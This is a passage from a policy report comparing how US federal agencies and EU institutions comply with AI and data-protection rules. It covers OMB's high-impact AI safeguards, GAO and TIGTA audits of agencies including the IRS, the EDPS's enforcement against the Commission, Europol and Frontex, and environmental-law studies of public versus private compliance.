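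That leaves the "principal basis" test, under which Copilot's status depends on how staff use it. Nobody's rights or safety depend on a scientist's meeting summary, but the software probably becomes high-impact if a manager uses it to rank job applicants, because screening for federal employment is on OMB's list.

While Copilot had the label, the laboratory had to put all seven safeguards in place by 3 April 2026, get a waiver, or stop using the software. Without the label, it doesn't need any of those safeguards. The Department of Energy can leave the nine safeguard fields blank or report Copilot together with other office tools. General security and privacy laws still apply, but they don't require anyone to test whether the summaries are accurate.

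The Energy Department was probably right to remove the high-impact label if staff use Copilot only for routine office work. The department did not reply to FedScoop, so its reasons are unknown. The definition of high-impact AI also covers decisions that significantly affect sensitive or classified information, which may be why a national laboratory applied the label. The department's chief AI officer can revisit the decision at any time but doesn't have to, even if managers start using Copilot for hiring.

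The test is much harder to apply to software that influences an official's decision. Suppose a model scores benefit claims for fraud, and an investigator reads the scores before choosing which claims to pursue. The agency can argue that the investigator's judgment is the principal basis for the decision, and M-25-21 expressly accepts that AI may be part of a decision in a listed category without being high-impact. M-24-10 was stricter because it presumed that a listed use needed safeguards if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which describes the fraud scores well. Under M-25-21, the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency must settle that question before it knows whether the presumption applies.

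Friedler told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover many more systems, including trivial ones, and the Stanford critics of the 2023 draft would probably object to that. The test would suit benefits and policing better than office software.

The share of federal AI uses with a risk label fell from about 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. This is consistent with a narrower definition, but part of the drop comes from NASA adding hundreds of research projects to its inventory. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%.

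#### Why agencies seldom ask for waivers

Agencies have hardly used the waiver. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 of the compliance plans that agencies had to publish by 30 September 2025. Most described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had granted one. Veterans Affairs, Labor and two small agencies said they had found no system that needed one.

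By April 2026, the Department of Energy was one of very few agencies with a waiver in its inventory. It had excused Los Alamos National Laboratory from the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it did not need a waiver under the memorandum.

A low number of waivers could mean that agencies are applying the safeguards, or that they find it easier to decide that a system isn't high-impact. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB, a public summary and a new certification every year, and it usually removes only some of the safeguards. Agencies can avoid all seven by deciding that a presumed high-impact system isn't high-impact, which requires only a written explanation and a public summary. Many of the 110 such decisions in the 2025 inventory may have been correct, but an official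 who wants to avoid the safeguards has little reason to request a waiver.

An agency can guard against this by having someone senior check the decisions. IRS policy requires an official to review findings that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, and to override them when necessary. OMB's memorandum allows the chief AI officer to do the same but does not require it.

### What GAO found in the inventories

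Before agencies had any AI safeguards to apply, they struggled with the much simpler duty to list their AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the fiscal 2022 AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 uses, some 200 of which were in operation, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 inventories were complete. The rest had gaps or errors, such as omitting whether a system was in use. Two agencies listed software they later decided was not AI.

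GAO also checked whether agencies had met the other AI requirements that applied to them, such as planning how to update their inventories. Ten agencies had met all of these requirements, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

By July 2025, 19 months after the review, agencies had carried out four of its 35 recommendations. The Office of Personnel Management carried out two, both about using staff exchanges to spread AI expertise. The Department of Transportation carried out the third by sending OMB a plan that GAO had asked for. GAO credited OMB with the fourth, a public timetable for AI policy, because President Biden's October 2023 executive order contained one. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the timetable no longer applies.

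This is a poor record, but 19 months is early to judge it, since agencies usually carry out about three-quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years. Some of the missing inventory fields may matter less now, because OMB has since changed what agencies must report. That change doesn't excuse the gaps GAO found in Homeland Security's 2023 inventory, which the department had offered as proof that it had fixed the problems.

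GAO's 2025 report counted 94 federal AI requirements with government-wide effect, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. The total is a weak argument for leniency towards agencies, because many of the requirements fall on a single central body. For example, one requires the General Services Administration to set up a centre of AI expertise, and others concern appointments to advisory committees. Several of the duties on ordinary agencies are meant to speed up the use of AI rather than make it safer. GAO described the requirements without checking whether agencies had met them, so the count doesn't measure compliance.

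### Privacy rules for AI

Federal agencies had privacy duties long before they had AI duties. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how they collect, use and share personal records. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy a system that handles information about identifiable people. The assessment describes what information the system collects, who sees it and how the agency protects it.

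AI makes these assessments harder to write. Suppose a Veterans Affairs hospital collects medical records to treat patients, and the department later uses them to train a model. An assessment of the original records system would not address whether the model could reveal a patient's diagnosis, or whether someone could delete one patient's data from it.

In a 2022 review, GAO found that privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI. Officials at 13 of those 20 agencies blamed a lack of expertise or federal guidance.

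GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on privacy published in March, then examined OMB's guidance itself. GAO held a three-day panel with 12 experts, who identified 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges in dealing with them. GAO judged that OMB could reasonably address 10 of the challenges, and found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two of those and partly addressed the other eight.

The eight include basic matters that OMB had not explained, such as how to assess an AI system's effects on privacy, how to keep sensitive data separate, and how to test a model without exposing the personal data in it. M-25-21 directed agencies to update their privacy policies by the end of December 2025 but did not list the privacy risks to consider. The panel said agencies were also unsure how far they had to consult the public on privacy assessments, so they might carry out the assessments inconsistently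 or start using AI before they had dealt with privacy problems.

"Partly addressed" covers a wide range, and OMB can't solve all eight problems on the list, such as the public's limited understanding of AI. GAO was also grading documents, which can make OMB look better than it should. It counted the shortage of skilled federal staff as fully addressed because M-25-21 encourages agencies to train and recruit them. In 2025, the year OMB issued that memorandum, the administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

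The experts also raised a problem with the Privacy Act, which lets an agency share personal records without consent for a "routine use" that the agency largely defines for itself in a public notice. A broadly worded notice could allow an agency to feed records into AI systems that nobody anticipated when people provided their information. Better guidance could discourage this, but only Congress can narrow the exemption.

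GAO made two recommendations to OMB, which offered no comments on the report. OMB's silence matters more than another agency's would, because OMB writes the privacy guidance that other agencies follow. An agency that wants to assess its AI properly may not know how, a problem GAO had reported more than three years earlier.

### The agencies' reasons

Agencies had difficulties in 2025 and 2026. A 43-day government shutdown began on 1 October 2025, and OMB postponed publishing that year's inventories from 2 December to 28 January 2026. Homeland Security then went through another partial shutdown, which had lasted more than 50 days when FedScoop reported on the April deadline.

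The shutdowns excuse some missed deadlines better than others. When FedScoop asked NASA and the Justice Department about their missing compliance plans or strategies, both mentioned the first shutdown. But those documents were due on 30 September, the day before it began, and reporters could find neither document for nine of the large agencies. Homeland Security has a better excuse for missing the April 2026 deadline, because it was short of money and staff when it needed to finish the work. However, Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that agencies knew the deadline was coming, and they had a full year under M-25-21.

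Staff losses probably did more damage. The IRS lost about 40% of its IT staff in 2025, according to its chief information officer. FedScoop reported that the tax inspector general found a 16% drop in one IT job classification. It also reported that an IRS official told GAO the agency might shelve a model for choosing tax returns to audit because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits would also leave the IRS with less data to train later models.

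A manager who has lost half a team can fairly blame the cuts for a missed deadline, but the government as a whole can't, because the same administration set the deadline and made the cuts. Similarly, a bank can't free itself from a law by dismissing its compliance department.

Agencies can also fairly complain that the rules keep changing. In 2024 the IRS issued its *Interim Guidance for New IRM 10.24.1, Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Principles* to carry out OMB's memo M-24-10. That November, the tax inspector general found that the IRS tracked its AI inconsistently, largely because federal guidance kept changing, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Reporting of AI Use Needs More Consistency, TIGTA Says* (2024). In March 2025 the IRS had to issue new instructions while it waited for the next version of OMB's memo, which arrived weeks later.

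The changes were smaller than the number of memoranda might suggest. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on much the same safeguards for two years. An agency that had tested its systems and assessed their impact under M-24-10 could have reused most of that work.

Some agencies made progress. The compliance plans show that Homeland Security had created the AI risk framework it promised the year before, and that Labor had started to record its safeguards on a standard form. Transportation has a committee that reviews the effects of its AI on safety and rights, and a central system that tracks labels, waivers and plans to reduce risks. In its plan, Transportation said that poor data, limited access to computing tools and slow approvals had held up its AI projects. Energy, by contrast, described its difficulties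 in almost the same words as the year before.

### Missing records and missing safeguards

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about reporting, because inventories and plans are what outsiders can see. Late plans and blank fields are poor evidence that a system is dangerous, since an agency may have tested the system thoroughly and failed only to publish the result. An agency can also publish a perfect entry for a system it never tested, and it has then failed to protect people. NASA's unfinished monitoring and EPA's non-compliant system are stronger evidence of danger, because both agencies recorded that a safeguard was missing.

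The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate GAO report on the agency. The Treasury's public inventory for 2025 lists only 61 of them, fewer than half. The other 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication. The IRS was allowed to leave them out, and describing how it detects fraud could help people evade taxes.

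In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) published an audit of how the IRS manages AI risks. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the auditors asked for evidence that staff had checked data quality in five AI uses. The IRS had documents describing the tests for one use and no testing documents for the other four. IRS managers said staff had done the checks but had not made it a priority to write them down or standardise them.

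If the managers were right, the protections were in place and the IRS failed only to document them. Five uses is also a small sample. But when a data scientist who ran an undocumented test leaves, a successor can't repeat the test to see whether the model has got worse, and a taxpayer who challenges an audit can't find out what the test showed. The IRS's staff losses make this a practical danger. The agency agreed with TIGTA and said it had already adopted standard procedures.

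TIGTA's other main finding is harder to attribute to paperwork. The IRS was already using high-impact AI without completed impact assessments, which it promised to finish by November 2026. M-25-21 requires that assessment before an agency puts a system into use, and it required agencies to stop using, by 3 April, any high-impact system that lacked one. The IRS therefore planned to finish a basic safeguard seven months late while the systems kept running. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, likewise reported that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases.

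A missing impact assessment is more than a gap in the files, because writing one requires staff to compare the AI with the existing process, consider whom it might harm and have an independent colleague look for problems. Until they do, a model that wrongly picks out one group of taxpayers could go unnoticed.

Monitoring at the IRS was also weak. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that TIGTA found the IRS's chatbot data unreliable, which limits the agency's ability to tell whether the chatbots work properly. A chatbot that answers general questions may not count as high-impact, in which case M-25-21 doesn't require the IRS to monitor it. A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer could still owe more tax and a penalty.

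## EU institutions under the European Data Protection Supervisor

The IRS was running high-impact AI without impact assessments, and because no auditor could order it to switch the AI off, it chose its own date for finishing them. EU institutions have less freedom because the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) can order them to change or stop what they do with personal data. The EDPS's record helps show whether public bodies follow rules more reliably when an outsider can enforce them.

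### A separate data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies and national authorities but not the EU's own institutions. Since December 2018, a separate law, Regulation 2018/1725, has applied similar rules to those institutions. It covers about 70 bodies, from the European Commission to small agencies. Each must have a legal ground for using personal data, state what it will use the data for, collect no more than it needs and delete what it no longer needs. These duties apply to any AI system that learns from or processes information about identifiable people.

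According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPS can reprimand an institution, order it to respect a person's rights, ban a particular use of data temporarily or permanently, impose a fine, or refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. It can fine an institution only for disobeying an order, and the maximum fine is far below what a company risks under the GDPR. Institutions must also consult the EDPS before they start certain high-risk uses of data.

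The EDPS is not fully independent of the bodies it supervises. The European Parliament and the Council appoint the Supervisor for five years from a list that the Commission draws up. Wojciech Wiewiórowski's term ended in December 2024, but the selection of the next Supervisor continued through 2025. He was still speaking for the office in August 2026, when Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC (2026), quoted him. A Supervisor who hopes for a second term has a reason to avoid offending the Commission. Wiewiórowski nevertheless made his toughest decision against the Commission nine months before his term ended.

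### The Commission's use of Microsoft 365

That decision concerned Microsoft 365, the package of email, document and video call software that the Commission's staff use. The EDPS opened its investigation in May 2021. The previous summer, in a judgment known as Schrems II, the Court of Justice had struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The EDPS had already advised EU institutions on using Microsoft's products and wanted to check whether the Commission had followed the advice.

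The EDPS's decision of 8 March 2024, announced in *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), found three main kinds of breach.

The first was that the Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft would collect or what it could use them for. When an official emails a member of the public, for example, Microsoft handles the message and also technical data, such as who sent it and when. The Commission was legally responsible for the data, but its contract gave it too little control over what happened to them.

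The Commission had also failed to ensure that data leaving the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) kept protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. The remaining breaches arose because the contract did too little to stop Microsoft from disclosing the Commission's data if a foreign government ordered it to and forbade it to tell the Commission.

The EDPS ordered the Commission to bring its use of the software into line with the law and, from 9 December 2024, to suspend all data flows to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision. An adequacy decision is the Commission's formal finding that a country protects personal data well enough. The order left most transfers to the United States unaffected, because in July 2023 the Commission had adopted such a decision for certified American companies, including Microsoft. A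 private company under investigation can't change the legal status of its own transfers in this way.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | The EDPS opens the investigation |
| 8 March 2024 | The EDPS finds breaches and issues its orders |
| May 2024 | The Commission and Microsoft sue the EDPS |
| 6 December 2024 | The Commission submits a compliance report |
| 9 December 2024 | The deadline for both orders |
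| 3 July 2025 | The Commission sends further contract changes and explanations |
| 11 July 2025 | The EDPS closes the case |
| 28 July 2025 | The Commission and Microsoft drop their lawsuits |

The Commission and Microsoft each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. When the EDPS announced its findings, the Commission had said that it was confident it complied with the law and that carrying out the orders could worsen its IT services. The lawsuits did not suspend the orders, so the Commission had to work on compliance while its case was pending.

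#### What changed

Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, told the Commission that it now controlled what happened when it used the software. The amended contract specifies the types of data and the purposes, and it binds Microsoft and its subcontractors to the Commission's documented instructions, even if Microsoft later changes how the services work. It also names the countries to which data may go. For data held in the European Economic Area, only EU or national law can now stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a demand to disclose it.

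Among the technical changes, Microsoft finished its "EU Data Boundary", a project to keep European customers' data in Europe, and committed to moving more of the relevant staff and data centres there. Microsoft had announced the project in 2021 for its European customers generally, so the EDPS was not solely responsible for it. The contract is better evidence of the decision's effect, because the Commission was still amending it eight days before the case closed.

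The Commission did not follow the suspension order exactly. Its own documents showed that some data had gone to countries without an adequacy decision after 9 December 2024. Wiewiórowski accepted that these transfers were limited and occasional, and that the Commission could rely on an exception for important reasons of public interest. He also took into account measures the Commission had scheduled but not yet carried out. This may have been sensible, because a strict stop could have interrupted the work of an institution with more than 30,000 staff. It also shows that an outside supervisor, like an internal one, can be flexible about a deadline.

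The case took four years and two months from the opening of the investigation to closure, and the investigation alone took almost three years. A company can release several generations of an AI model in that time. The closure does not confirm that the Commission complies with the rest of Regulation 2018/1725, as the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025) notes.

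No court ruled on whether the EDPS had interpreted the law correctly. In its annual report, the EDPS presents the withdrawal of the lawsuits as confirmation that its findings were relevant, but the Commission had little to gain from continuing its suit once the EDPS had closed the case.

The benefits may spread, because the Commission negotiates the Microsoft contract on behalf of other EU institutions and has offered them the improved terms. Many officials use AI through Microsoft 365, which incorporates Copilot, the assistant that the US Department of Energy first labelled high-impact and then relabelled. An institution that doesn't know how its supplier handles ordinary emails is unlikely to know how an AI assistant processes them.

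#### The cloud investigation that ended without a decision

The EDPS had opened a second investigation on the same day in May 2021, into EU institutions' use of cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. The first investigation led to a better contract, but the EDPS closed the second in February 2025 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It said it wanted to avoid inconsistency while the Microsoft 365 lawsuits were pending, and that it had limited resources and other priorities. It also said institutions had become more aware of their duties on data transfers, and it may reopen the case.

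### Europol's unsorted data

National police forces send Europol, the EU's police agency, large datasets such as the contents of seized phones and servers. A suspected drug dealer's phone, for example, also holds messages from relatives, a dentist and a child's school. The law at the time allowed Europol to keep data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, witnesses and victims, so it had to sort each dataset and delete the rest.

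The EDPS began an inquiry into Europol in 2019 and admonished it in September 2020 for storing large volumes of unsorted data. More than a year later, Europol had taken some measures but still had not done what the EDPS asked, according to the EDPS (2022). On 3 January 2022 the EDPS therefore ordered Europol to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Digital Watch's *EDPS orders Europol to erase personal data not related to crime* reported that Europol had six months to sort each dataset and then had to erase any data still unsorted. Europol had a year to deal with the data it already held, according to The Record's *EU orders Europol to delete data on citizens*.

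Europol objected that the order would damage its ability to analyse large and complex datasets for national police. Ylva Johansson, then the European commissioner for home affairs, called the potential risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Their practical concern has some merit, because investigators who seize a criminal network's phone records may need more than six months to work out which of thousands of numbers belong to its members.

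Europol never had to meet the one-year deadline. In June 2022, less than six months after the order, the European Parliament and the Council amended Europol's founding law. The amendment gave Europol up to 18 months to sort new data, or three years in justified cases. Two transitional provisions, Articles 74a and 74b, also let it keep processing data it already held, under certain conditions. The news service Agence Europe reported that the French presidency of the Council had helped make the change possible, and that member states considered the data crucial for fighting crime. France also led the governments' campaign for security exemptions in the AI Act.

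#### The EDPS in court

The EDPS sued the Parliament and the Council in September 2022. It argued that the two provisions made unlawful processing legal after the fact and undermined its independence, since lawmakers could cancel any order that an agency disliked.

The General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible on 6 September 2023 because the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS (Agence Europe, *Protection of personal data, General Court of EU dismisses as inadmissible*). The EDPS appealed. In May 2025 the Advocate General, a member of the Court of Justice who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, supported the EDPS (Riehle, *AG*). But the judges ruled against the EDPS on 17 November 2026, in a case that CDE Universitat de València (2026) lists as C-698/23 P.

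The Commission, the Parliament and the Council can challenge an EU law without showing that it affects them. The Court held that the EDPS lacks this privilege and must show that a law directly affects its own legal position, which it had failed to do. In *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, Baldari (2026) reports the judges' reasoning that the EDPS has a limited mandate because it is not a constitutional body.

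In the Swedish commentary *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, Alexandersson (2026) objects that the Court missed the main problem. The EDPS kept all its formal powers, but the amendment had removed the effect of an order it had already made. The title, which says the ruling makes the EDPS meaningless, goes too far, since the EDPS can still issue orders to Europol under the amended law. Alexandersson also notes that the Court did not decide whether the amendment was lawful or whether Europol's processing respects fundamental rights. People whose data Europol kept could raise those questions in court, but most of them have no way of knowing that their details were on someone else's phone.

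A defender of the amendment could say the system worked as it should. The EDPS applied the law as it stood, and elected lawmakers who decided it was too strict changed it in public and added conditions. That is more legitimate than an agency quietly ignoring an order. But the governments that voted in the Council also run the police forces that supply Europol's data and use its analysis. A company can lobby against a regulator's order but has no vote on the law behind it.

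#### New powers for Europol

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed another new law for Europol, which may soon give the agency more data. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, argues that the proposal would extend Europol's work with private companies and its connections to national police systems without fixing the weaknesses in Europol's accountability. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes the proposal as part of a wider plan to use more AI in policing. The EDPS asked for robust safeguards and real oversight, according to Eunews' *Europol* (2026).

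A companion proposal would make the data protection rules for the EU's police and justice agencies more consistent. Wiewiórowski said the EDPS had long called for a consistent framework, so he does not regard every planned change as a step back.

In July 2026 the campaign group Front-Lex asked the EDPS to ban any Europol data processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). The request followed an investigation by journalists, and the EDPS would have to test the complaint's allegations.

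### Frontex and its interviews with migrants

Frontex, the EU's border agency, interviews people caught crossing the EU's external borders about their journeys and the smugglers who helped them. The EDPS audited this work in October 2022 and made 32 recommendations. It had serious concerns about whether Frontex collected the information fairly. Someone who has just come off a boat may not realise that they can refuse to answer, or that their answers could reach the police.

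An inspection on the Greek island of Lesvos in 2023 strengthened these concerns. In 2024 the EDPS opened a formal investigation, partly because Frontex had carried out the recommendations slowly or incompletely. In a separate decision published in early 2025, the EDPS reprimanded Frontex for sending suspects' data to Europol without first checking that each transfer was strictly necessary.

By May 2025, five of the 32 recommendations were still pending and ten had become part of the formal investigation, which leaves 17 that Frontex had dealt with in some way. The EDPS stopped following up the audit in November 2025, after Frontex adopted rules on collecting data about suspects and passing it to Europol, and left Frontex responsible for finishing the remaining security measures. The EDPS sent Frontex its preliminary findings from the formal investigation during 2025 and asked for a response,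 but more than three years after the audit it had not reached a final decision on the most serious concern.

### Decisions and audits that concern AI

The EDPS has so far done most of its AI work under data protection law, and much of that work concerns Europol. In 2025 it issued eight opinions on projects that Europol had to submit before starting. Several involved machine learning, including models that sort data Europol has not yet categorised. The EDPS confirmed that the special rules added in 2022 apply to such data, so the amendment that let Europol avoid the deletion order also governs how it can use AI on unsorted data.

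A Europol project shows how consultation in advance can work. The agency planned a tool to find faces in images and videos and automatically blur those of children. It wanted to refine the underlying model with publicly available data, but it was unclear which legal rules would cover this. Europol paused the consultation and decided to resubmit the project with an updated impact assessment. The pause may have done some harm, since the tool was meant to protect children, but Europol faced the legal question before it used anyone's photographs.

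In July 2025 the EDPS and national experts also inspected Europol's use of facial recognition, among other matters. The annual report gives the inspection's scope but no findings.

Outside policing, the EDPS looked into how the Commission selects trainees for its Blue Book programme, in particular whether software alone was making the decisions. It closed this preliminary inquiry on 25 July 2025 but then opened an audit and carried out checks at the Commission's traineeship office. It also audited HUMAINT, a Commission research project on human behaviour and machine intelligence, and found weaknesses in how long the project kept data, its legal grounds for using sensitive data, and its data security.

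Another system, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), will affect far more people. It will screen visitors who don't need a visa, partly by using an algorithm to compare them with risk profiles. The EDPS sits on a board that advises on the system's effects on fundamental rights and that met five times in 2025. The EDPS also told Europol to set clear, documented criteria for putting people on the ETIAS watchlist. This is advice rather than enforcement, and much will depend on whether the EDPS is willing to issue orders once the system is running.

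### Supervising AI under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EDPS is the market surveillance authority for EU institutions' AI, so it checks whether systems in use comply with the Act and can take action against those that don't. For certain high-risk systems, it is also the notified body, which assesses a system before anyone uses it. The EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) sets out its plans for both tasks.

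Certification and market surveillance could conflict. If the EDPS certified a face-matching system for a border agency and the system later misidentified travellers, the EDPS would have to investigate a system it had approved. The annual report describes work to separate the AI tasks from the older data protection tasks, but this keeps certification and market surveillance together. Companies usually deal with a private certifier and a public regulator, which can correct each other's mistakes.

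The EDPS has prepared by surveying the AI that institutions use, and in December 2025 it published the results in its *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies*. Institutions mostly use off-the-shelf tools rather than build their own, and many of the systems they reported were still pilots or in development. The systems most likely to have serious effects on people are in migration, policing and employment. Institutions took part voluntarily (EU Law Live, *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*). US agencies, by contrast, are legally required to list their AI, and the public can look up most entries individually.

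Official lists also miss AI that staff use at work without permission. The EDPS warned that employees of EU institutions sometimes use tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini in this way, and told institutions to include such use in their risk assessments.

The EDPS set up an AI unit in October 2024. In 2025 it held two meetings for a network of AI contacts in the institutions and launched a pilot sandbox, in which institutions can test a system with the regulator's guidance before they deploy it. It was preparing for the main high-risk rules to start in August 2026, but they were postponed to December 2027. Wiewiórowski said he could not be happy about the postponement but accepted that some changes were necessary, Eunews reported. Until then, the EDPS can enforce the Act's bans and transparency duties, but not the high-risk rules, which matter most for systems in policing and recruitment.

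#### Money and staff

The EDPS's 2025 budget was about €27 million, 11% more than the year before, largely because of its new duties in AI and cybersecurity. Part of the money funds the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate their work.

The office seems to lack staff more than money. It spent 92.5% of its budget and attributed part of the underspend to having slightly more vacant posts than expected. In the same year, it cited limited resources when it closed the cloud investigation. It recruited 19 people in 2025, but specialists who can audit an AI system are scarce, and the companies that build such systems also want to hire them.

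The EDPS received 2,725 complaints outside its remit in 2025, almost five times as many as in 2024. It linked the rise to automated and AI-based tools that may send people to the wrong regulator. The office answered every complaint.

### How often institutions comply

Microsoft 365, Europol and Frontex are three prominent cases among some 70 institutions, so they may reveal little about how most of the institutions behave. The EDPS doesn't publish a compliance rate, and the share of its investigations that end in a finding of a breach can't serve as one, because it opens investigations where it already suspects a problem.

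The closest figure concerns data breaches, such as an email with medical details sent to the wrong person. Institutions have to report most breaches to the EDPS within 72 hours of discovering them, where feasible. In 2025 they reported 97 breaches, 71 of them (73%) on time. The late share was about the same as in 2024. Some delays were justified because the institution was still working out whose data it had exposed, while others came from slow internal approval. The figure leaves out breaches that nobody noticed or reported, so the true rate of compliance is probably lower.

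An EDPS survey published in September 2025 found that institutions understood data protection impact assessments better than in 2020, but many still did too little to analyse risks in depth, describe how they would reduce them, or use the assessments' results when making decisions. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessments could have the same weaknesses. The EDPS also closed its follow-up of audits of 21 websites without rechecking every recommendation.

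Some breaches involved clear rules that needed no technical skill to follow. The Committee of the Regions and the European Defence Agency each dismissed its data protection officer, the employee who monitors compliance, without first getting the EDPS's consent. The EDPS reprimanded both, taking into account that they had admitted responsibility and made corrections. The law also required the Commission to consult the supervisory authorities on its public information about the Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of visitors to the Schengen area, but the Commission did not do so.

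Complaints are a poor measure of harm to people outside the EU institutions. The EDPS received 133 valid complaints in 2025 and had 180 open at the end of the year. Most came from the institutions' employees, who know their rights and whom to contact. A migrant interviewed on Lesvos is much less likely to complain, even though a mistake in a border or police database could harm them far more than a mishandled personnel file would harm an official.

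Together, the figures suggest that EU institutions comply fairly often but not reliably, even with an outside supervisor. They can't show whether the institutions would do worse without one.

### Outside orders and internal mandates

The Microsoft 365 case and the US deadline for high-impact AI both required a public body to fix or stop something by a set date. The Commission satisfied the EDPS seven months late, and the IRS planned to finish its impact assessments about seven months after OMB's deadline. But the Commission had to convince an outside regulator that had published the breaches and could reject its evidence, while the IRS's lapse became public because an inspector general happened to audit its AI that year.

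The power to give orders does not ensure compliance by itself. Most US agencies were still breaching CISA's binding directive on cloud security months after its deadline. The EDPS put years of expert work into one institution and could have fined it for disobedience, whereas CISA had to cover a hundred agencies and could not penalize them. When the EDPS relies on recommendations, as it did at first with Frontex, institutions respond as slowly as US agencies do to GAO.

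The American system has better coverage, because FISMA requires a yearly evaluation of every agency. The EDPS carried out six audits or visits in 2025. At that rate it would take almost 12 years to reach each of the roughly 70 institutions once, although it concentrates on those with the greatest risks. An agency that expects a visit once a decade has less reason to keep its records in order than one evaluated every year.

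Both systems also let the government change a rule that its own bodies have trouble following, but the EU makes this harder. OMB replaced one memo with another to drop the duty to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them. The Commission's proposal had to pass both the Parliament, where the Greens voted against it, and the Council before it could free Europol from the deletion order. The new rules still set conditions and time limits on the data Europol could keep.

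## Public bodies and companies compared: compliance and penalties

None of the audits of US agencies and EU institutions looked at a company, so they can't show which sector complies better. A fair comparison needs public and private organisations that do similar work, owe the same duty and have their breaches counted in the same way. A county-owned hospital and a company-owned hospital that burn the same fuel come close to meeting these conditions, because both must obey the US Clean Air Act and the same inspectors record their violations. This kind of comparison isn't yet possible under AI law, because the EU's main rules for high-risk AI don't start until December 2027 and the United States has no general AI law that covers both sectors. The best evidence therefore comes from environmental law.

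### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro made the closest comparison so far. For air pollution, they used EPA records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For drinking water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned nearly 89% of these.

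A raw comparison could mislead if, for example, public hospitals tended to be in poorer areas. Konisky and Teodoro therefore used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much ownership matters after accounting for size, past violations, earlier action by regulators, state, year, and the surrounding county's income, racial make-up and unemployment rate.

| Measure | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Increase relative to the average |
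|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules at some point in the year | About 1 percentage point more likely | 9% |
| Being a high-priority air violator | About 1 percentage point more likely | 20% |
| Health violations at water utilities, such as too much of a contaminant | 0.02 more a year | 14% |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities, such as a missed test | 0.18 more a year | 29% |

The differences are consistent but modest. Among 100 public power plants and hospitals, about one more would break the air rules in a given year than among 100 similar private ones. The gap in monitoring violations is the most relevant to AI, because AI safeguards also consist largely of testing, recording and reporting. A utility can exceed a contaminant limit because its river is dirty, but it usually misses a test because of poor management.

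Regulators also seemed to treat public violators more leniently. A public power plant or hospital that broke air pollution rules was about 20% less likely to receive a financial penalty than a private one. The estimates for other kinds of enforcement also suggested more lenient treatment, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro explain both patterns by politics. A regulator can threaten to close a private firm, but the EPA could hardly close the US Navy. Regulators may also depend on a public body's services or see its managers as colleagues. A public body that loses to a regulator can also appeal to politicians. When environmental laws blocked its Tellico Dam, the Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court, then won an exemption from Congress. Europol similarly escaped its deletion order through a change in the law. These cases fit the explanation, but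 the regressions don't test it directly, and public facilities may differ from private ones in ways the records don't show, such as the age of their equipment.

The result is also a limited guide to federal AI. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and about 95% of the public water utilities in the study, so it is better evidence about town councils than about the IRS. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air analysis to every type of large facility, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

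### Later studies of drinking water

The largest later study matches Konisky and Teodoro's findings on health violations but seems to contradict those on monitoring. In *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), Fu, Liu and Swallow analysed more than two million violations from 1988 to 2017. Per 1,000 systems, public water systems had about six more health violations a year than private ones but about 94 fewer monitoring and reporting violations.

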